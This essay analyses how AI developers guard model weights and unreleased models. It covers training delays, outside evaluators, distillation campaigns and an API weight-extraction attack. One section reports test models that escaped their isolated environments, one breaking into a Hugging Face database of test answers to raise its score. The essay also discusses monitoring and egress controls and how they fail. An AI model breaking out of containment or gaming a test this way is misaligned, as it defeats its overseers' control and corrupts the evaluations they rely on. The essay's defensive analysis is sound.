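Anthropic also says that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers this typical of what companies across the industry find when they use AI to search for flaws. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain. Some may have been minor errors in settings, and a few may have offered a way to reach the weights. If the search caught 99 per cent of the issues, about 180 would be left, and an attacker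 could use a similar model to look for them.

Some press accounts confused this delay with others. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was holding back the public release of its latest model for six weeks. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to pretrain. Amodei's essay also mentions two delays to models that already existed, and Johnson quotes the passage:

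| What Anthropic delayed | Why |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | To protect weights from theft and improve alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | The filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

Only the delay to pretraining was mainly about theft. Better misuse filters do nothing to protect the weights.

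### What better security costs in research speed

Rosen says the companies need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers, and restrict which employees can see sensitive information. Each of these measures slows research. On an isolated network, a researcher who needs a new software tool for an experiment can't just download it. Someone has to check the tool and bring it in. When access is restricted, an engineer who needs a file from another team has to ask for it and wait.

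Security also takes people away from other work. In April 2026, months before the training delay, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left pretraining for safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Through this effort, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

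The training delay gives a rough measure of how much of its lead a developer gives up for security. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese companies. These figures probably overstate the loss, since researchers can keep running smaller experiments while they wait to start the main run.

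A theft could cost more. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its Chinese competitors and would lose that whole lead if they stole its next model. A six-week delay then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by more than

6 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.23,

or 23 percentage points. With a twelve-month lead, the threshold falls to about 12 points. Those are large reductions for six weeks' work, so a company that cared only about its lead might reasonably decide against the delay. The calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else.

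Some measures are much less of a burden. Hardware security keys take researchers a few seconds to use, and AI has made it faster to find and repair software flaws. A developer can also keep its strictest rules for a few models and let most research go on as before, as Anthropic seems to be doing with its restricted clusters. This limits the burden as long as the less protected research doesn't reveal how to build the protected models.

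### Why a company in a race may underinvest

A company that delays for the sake of security falls behind its rivals, even though they share the benefit. Suppose two American developers are both nine months ahead of China. If one stops for six weeks, the other immediately gains six weeks on it. If Chinese spies then steal a model from the developer that didn't stop, both lose much of their lead over China. Each would therefore prefer that the other wait. If both waited, neither would gain on the other, but each needs some assurance that the other will keep its word.

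Anthropic uses a similar argument to explain why it won't promise SL4 by itself. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a real difficulty, but every competitor can use the same excuse, so nobody acts. The argument also applies more to long pauses than to ordinary security work, because a company doesn't have to stop competing to reduce the number of people who can copy its weights.

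In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Amodei proposes a "race to the top" instead, in which companies compete to be responsible. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's decision to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic did is consistent with this. The training delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors, since its share price rose on the day of the announcement.

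Competition of this kind works best for what outsiders can see. A job applicant can find out whether a company admits evaluators or has postponed a training run, but not whether its limit on outbound data has exceptions or how many people at a cloud provider can access the weights. If two companies made the same public promises and one spent ten times as much on keeping them, applicants and customers would not know which to reward.

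## What is different about guarding a model that has not been released?

After training a model, the developer spends weeks or months testing what it can do and adding safeguards before selling access. Until then, only insiders can use it. Some models are never released. A model may be too dangerous to offer to everyone, too large to serve to millions of customers without losing money, or worth more to the company as a tool for its own research. Many unreleased models are experiments. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic says that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

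Many people have access to an unreleased model. Staff use it at work, contractors rate its answers, outside evaluators test it, and chosen partners may get early access. AI agents also work on the same systems. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, models inside the companies increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors. An attacker who takes over one agent may therefore be able to reach the next model through it.

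### Internal versions without safeguards

Developers deliberately keep some versions without safeguards. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help design a weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer, so companies make "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several other kinds. Researchers train "model organisms" to misbehave, for example by cheating on tests, so that they can study the fault. They also train versions on material such as biological data to find out the worst a model could do after release. OpenAI offers vetted security specialists GPT-5.5 Cyber, which is more permissive about security work than the ordinary model.

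Someone who steals a model's weights gains little from a helpful-only version, because retraining a stolen model to stop refusing is already cheap. A helpful-only version matters more to intruders who can use a model but can't copy it, because they can't retrain it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

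*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger security for any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one. That security should at least be able to stop OC4 attackers, a level above the reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's safety policy already includes part of this idea, since it requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company releases them. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached that threshold in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

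The policy gives little detail about the extra security. It also depends on someone testing the model, and a company may never test a version that a small team uses for research. A developer therefore needs a list of all its internal models before it can decide which ones to guard most heavily.

### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted release

A restricted release gives a model to chosen outsiders before the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) calls it the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. That ability helps attackers as much as defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to about 40 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software first. An attacker who later gets a similar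 model cannot use the flaws they have already fixed.

The partners' head start is useful only if attackers don't get the model too, and each partner adds staff, suppliers and passwords that attackers could exploit. A contractor's login helped outsiders reach Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. But partners send requests to the model without receiving its weights, so Anthropic can cut off a misused account.

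The existence of an unreleased model can itself be a secret. A spy who learns that a company has an unusually capable model, and what it is called, knows what to look for. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system exposed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it.

Anthropic split its next generation into two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5, which is public and has broader filters, and Claude Mythos 5, which is available by invitation only. This is a sensible way to control what customers can use, but it does little against theft of the weights. The filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, which is therefore only as well protected as the least secure of those servers.

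### Model 2, a model for internal use

Anthropic disclosed the existence of Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report and said it had no plans to release it. The company described the model as noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been. Staff use it heavily to write code, carry out longer tasks as an agent and generate training data. Anthropic was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

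More capable models followed within weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, based on an eleven-week investigation by METR, reports that Model 3 finished training in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR's estimate of overall progress is much lower. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributes most of the speed-up to AI.

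These figures help explain why a thief might prefer an internal model. Anyone can buy access to a public model, so stealing its weights mainly gets the thief free use without safeguards or monitoring. A rival that stole Model 4, which is not for sale, would gain an ability that no other outsider has, and could use it to write code and training data for its own next model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, adds that Chinese developers could distil a stolen internal model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, and so get around US export controls. It also warns that if a saboteur tampered with a model that writes training data, the fault could pass into the models that learn from that data.

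A theft would also be harder to recognise. If a foreign company's service suddenly became much better, outside researchers could look for odd similarities between its answers and those of a public American model, but they can't do this with a model they have never used.

In one respect, though, an internal model is easier to guard. Suppose 5,000 employees each read 50,000 words a day from it. At six bytes per word, that is

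5,000 × 50,000 × 6 = 1.5 billion bytes,

or 1.5 gigabytes a day, compared with the 600 gigabytes that OpenAI was sending to its customers in Greenblatt's example. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would take more than three and a half years to leave, or about 83 days after sixteenfold compression. The developer could set the egress limit far lower than for a public service, as long as the model's agents and the code they write stay inside the protected network. The headcount and the word count are invented, but a company would need very different ones to lose the advantage.

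### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. They told the US government about the weaknesses and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

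Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently, publishing them in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, so other cryptographers could study them without putting anyone at risk. The December findings concern cryptography now in use. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

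Keeping the methods secret helps only while the models stay secure. A thief with the weights wouldn't need the researchers' notes, because the model could probably produce similar results. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that they don't depend on one lucky prompt. Both companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but these would do little to restrain someone who had stolen the weights.

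This case shows why the theft of an unreleased model can be worse than the theft of a public one. When a company releases a model that can find weaknesses, defenders can start using it on their own systems the same day attackers can. If someone steals the model before release, only the thief and the developer can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic know more about these weaknesses than almost anyone and are hurrying to replace the affected cryptography, but they expect this to take until the first half of 2027. Someone who had stolen one of the models on the day of the announcement could have had nearly seven months before even those two companies finished. Other organisations may take much longer. Replacing the cryptography also doesn't protect encrypted messages that a spy has already recorded and may be able to read later.

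How much damage a thief could do depends on how serious the weaknesses are, which outsiders can't judge. The danger from theft is also smaller if other developers are about to make the same discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to be continuing, and give as a reason that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Stopping would avoid creating new secrets for someone to steal, but would leave defenders unprepared if a rival found the same weaknesses and told nobody.

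### What the model itself can reach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models without their usual safeguards. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but the models got out and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held the answers to the test, apparently to get a better score.

A day before it reported this, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model, known for its results in mathematics, had found a way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. According to Transformer, the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

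OpenAI concluded in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November, California sued the company and cited the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. State AI safety laws may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

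Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on July 30. It was also testing models without cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. One of the models was unreleased.

Nobody has reported that a model copied its own weights out of a company in any of these cases. But they show that a developer must limit what the model itself can reach, in addition to controlling people's access to it. Locked doors and staff vetting do little to stop a program that the company itself has started. Telling the model to stay inside didn't work at OpenAI, so the barriers have to work no matter what the model tries.

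An egress limit helps against a model that tries to send out its own weights, because it limits how much data can leave no matter who sends it. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, since the commands for a break-in can take up only a few kilobytes. A test environment also needs strict control over where data can go, and the safest rule is no internet connection. If an agent needs access to other systems, the developer can give it an account that opens only what the task requires and expires when the task is done. Two-person approval should apply to agents too, with people as the approvers.

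The developer also needs records that the agent can't alter. METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems may start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. It also describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

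### Letting evaluators in

The better a company guards an unreleased model, the less anyone else knows about it. In September 2026, Amodei and then Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about the company's models would help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic wants to show it to a few evaluators, who can publish their conclusions.

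Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to quite different terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's arrangement, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreements OpenAI announced on November 16.

| Evaluator | Task and length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and practices on an ongoing basis | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can redact narrow categories but can't veto findings |
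| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer | Approved staff only; Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour arising in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
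| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

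The best argument for outside access is that it has already led to a different judgement. Anthropic's August risk report put the company below its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it describes as a doubling of the pace of progress. METR read a private version along with other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to reach that conclusion without this access. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos.

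The security argument against evaluators is that each one is another person whom a spy can recruit or whose account a hacker can use. But a few more people add little risk. In the earlier example of 50 people with access, adding six evaluators raises the yearly chance of at least one failure from 4.9 to 5.4 per cent. Evaluators also rarely need to copy the weights, because they can test a model through the same hardened interface as other staff.

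Research secrets are a bigger problem, because an evaluator has to read about training methods to judge them and may later work with a competitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for this reason. The METR team also keeps its work secret from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's confidentiality rules have six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. The precautions are reasonable, since evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

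Secrecy can also deprive readers of much of what they need to check an evaluator's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details private, but doing so means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

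Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough to deserve that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank examiners, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The terms that Anthropic announced a month later partly answer this criticism by letting METR publish unwelcome findings and publicly dispute redactions, but they don't give METR a right to keep its access.

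The criticism of OpenAI is more about access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also make it easier to keep embarrassing facts from assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

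Time also limits outside assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged the problem themselves. The new engagements last longer, which should help.

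None of the four tasks at OpenAI covers whether someone could steal the weights. METR's role at Anthropic is broader, and Amodei's original pledge included checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which could extend to security. To check security without revealing much, an evaluator could audit two-person approval as described earlier and count the copies of each unreleased model. The evaluator would not have to open the weights file, and the published result could be a few sentences long.

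## Does weight security matter if rivals can imitate or match the models?

A sceptic might accept that thieves could copy a model's weights but doubt that preventing this is worthwhile. The sceptic would argue that rivals can imitate any model on sale by distilling it, and that developers who publish their weights match each closed model within months. If both claims are right, even well-guarded weights soon lose most of their value, and a developer that slows its research to reach SL4 or SL5 gains little.

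### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A rival would go about it roughly like this:

1. It starts with a student that it has already pre-trained, using its own chips and data.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of tasks of the kind it wants the student to learn, such as fixing faults in software.
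3. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

In the last step, the training program gives the student a penalty of −ln *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability that the student assigned to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 1.6 for a probability of 20 per cent and 0.2 for one of 80 per cent. The program adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty, much as in pre-training.

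Rivals particularly want the reasoning that the teacher model produces before its final answer. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, says that gains from copied reasoning spread to tasks that the collected exchanges hardly covered. In Anthropic's own experiments, these gains included dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, but the teacher's safeguards did not carry over.

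A model trained on another model's output can't learn directly from answers that the other model never gave. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this explains why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is oddly weak at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Claude Fable, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. The institutes had turned off the US models' filters, so they saw abilities that a rival training on filtered output could not.

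The explanation is plausible, but another Chinese model doesn't fit it well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model about six months behind the frontier overall and only about four months behind in hacking. Anthropic accuses Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, of distillation too, so one would expect GLM-5.2 to have the same weakness.

### The campaigns Anthropic describes

Anthropic says that it has disrupted distillation by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It gives these totals for five of them:

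| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Also passed customers' requests to Claude without telling them |
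| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning and used Claude to clean it up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

According to Anthropic, the other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which used a shell company to set up a service reselling access to American models.

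The Alibaba-linked campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. It peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 per account. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the whole campaign collected about 151 billion tokens. That is less than 1 per cent of the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a training run. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million tokens for Fable's output. At that price, the campaign's tokens would cost about $7.6 million. Distillation is a cheap way to improve an existing model, but it doesn't replace pre-training.

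These are Anthropic's figures, and outsiders can't check them without its account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. According to Exame, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies two days before the report came out.

China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' claims the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. The Chinese companies have said less. According to Euronext (2026), Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked in June about an earlier letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges. It did not answer the Global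 Times either. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Anthropic objects to people using it without permission and through fake accounts, which the ministry didn't address in its answer.

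### How developers detect and limit distillation

Volume alone doesn't identify a distiller, because a business with an automated product might send 860 requests a day. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to the same network of resellers, and tries to trace the network to an organisation before acting against it. In the Alibaba case, the accounts shared a fixed prompt that asked Claude to write out its reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them as one operation. Anthropic also runs classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's abilities, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

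Banning accounts only slows a determined distiller. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic's February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic therefore also tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Some companies got around this by manipulating the conversation so that Claude revealed the full reasoning. Anthropic responded by stopping customers from editing the messages, tools or instructions around a piece of reasoning, as *Preserved thinking* describes. The restriction covers every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's API, but only new accounts on several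 older models. Anthropic acknowledges that honest customers had good reasons to make such edits.

There are signs that these limits work. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. The switch helped Anthropic more than it helped the competitor. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, says DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning. It estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if the curbs on distillation and chips hold.

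### Can customers extract the weights themselves?

Distillation copies behaviour, but researchers have also recovered real weights through a public interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked on the last layer, which turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = **W** × **g**

Here **g** is the list of internal numbers and **W** is that layer's grid of weights. The vocabulary is much bigger than *h*, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. The researchers could work out *h* and then **W** from more than *h* sets of scores, apart from a choice of coordinates that the scores don't reveal.

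Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that recovering it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. Their method relied on interfaces that returned token probabilities and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

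The layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the total. The paper shows that a public interface can leak weights, but its method recovers far less than a whole model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates from 2026 of how far China trails the US in AI range from a few weeks to most of a year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says that before Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, American AI leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In November, Amodei still said that US companies are usually at most six to 12 months ahead. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but worse than Fable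 5, which was then about a month old. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

Several groups measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open one. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index of ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, cover only hacking.

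| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, July release | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

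SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

So the second premise is roughly right for models on sale, and three to seven months is a reasonable summary of the gap. The gap has also been narrowing. AISI's figure for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025.

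The true gap is larger than these numbers indicate, because developers can prepare their models for well-known public tests and open-weight models do worse on private ones. On GPQA, a public science exam, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, the same as Opus 4.8. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights in November. If Anthropic had been using a model that good internally for two months before releasing it, the real lag was about four months.

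The second premise also depends on the first. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot bring them level. If he is right, open-weight developers keep up partly because they can copy closed models, and they would fall further behind a model that nobody outside its developer could use.

### What would a theft gain a rival six months behind?

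Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it internally for three months, and releases it in April. A rival is six months behind, so its own model reaches the same level in October. The value of a stolen copy depends on when the rival has it working:

| Rival has a working copy in | What outsiders can do by then | Head start from the theft |
|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing, since the model is internal | 9 months |
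| April | Buy access and begin distilling | 6 months |
| July | Use models trained on its answers | 3 months |
| October | Use the rival's own equal model | None |

If models lose their value quickly, as sceptics argue, that also helps defenders, because the faster the value falls, the less time their defences have to hold. For example, an egress limit that stretches the transfer over six months would make a theft begun in April worthless by the time it finished.

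From April, the rival can also buy access to the model and get much of the benefit without stealing the weights. A copy of the weights would still be better for distillation, because it would give the rival the full reasoning and the probability of every possible token, with no filters and no risk of having its accounts closed. But a spy agency might reasonably decide that these advantages didn't justify a major operation.

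Stealing a model gains a rival more if the model is unreleased, because the rival has no other way to use it. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. If the developer in the example never released its model, the rival would have no answers to learn from and might need until the following January to match it. A copy stolen when training finished would then give the rival a year's head start.

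Each month of lead also represents more progress than it used to. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as an eleven-month lead did before October 2025.

The lag gives the public time to prepare. AISI describes it as a period when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before others get similar hacking abilities without the safeguards. If someone steals a model's weights, the people the thief chooses to attack lose that time.

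### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models have real advantages, which makes it less odd to let companies publish them while spending so much to stop other models from being stolen. Defenders have already relied on open-weight models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the closed models' safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

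Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Researchers can study its inner workings. CAISI could download GLM-5.2's weights and test the model on its own servers instead of relying on Z.ai's service. Outside testers can't do that with a closed model, and a test run through a company's own service may measure a different model from the one the company names. Anthropic claims, for example, that Moonshot quietly answered some Kimi customers with Claude.

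Another advantage of open-weight models is competition, since any company with servers can sell access to them, which pushes prices towards the cost of computing. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 for each hacking task it reliably solved, compared with $15 for Opus 4.6. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

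The main argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models is that nobody can take them back. Amodei worries especially about biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years to produce. But he opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly proposes that developers publish weights only after showing that they can manage the risks.

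If a thief keeps a stolen model secret, the theft brings none of the benefits of publishing it. Developers can also publish old models while still guarding new ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting US developers from competition law so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, they would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent risk tests.

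### Which parts of the sceptic's argument survive?

The sceptic is right that weight security can't protect a lead by itself. A developer could keep its weights in an SL5 facility and still lose much of its advantage if rivals train their models on the answers it sells. A developer that wants to keep that advantage also has to monitor customer accounts for signs of this copying.

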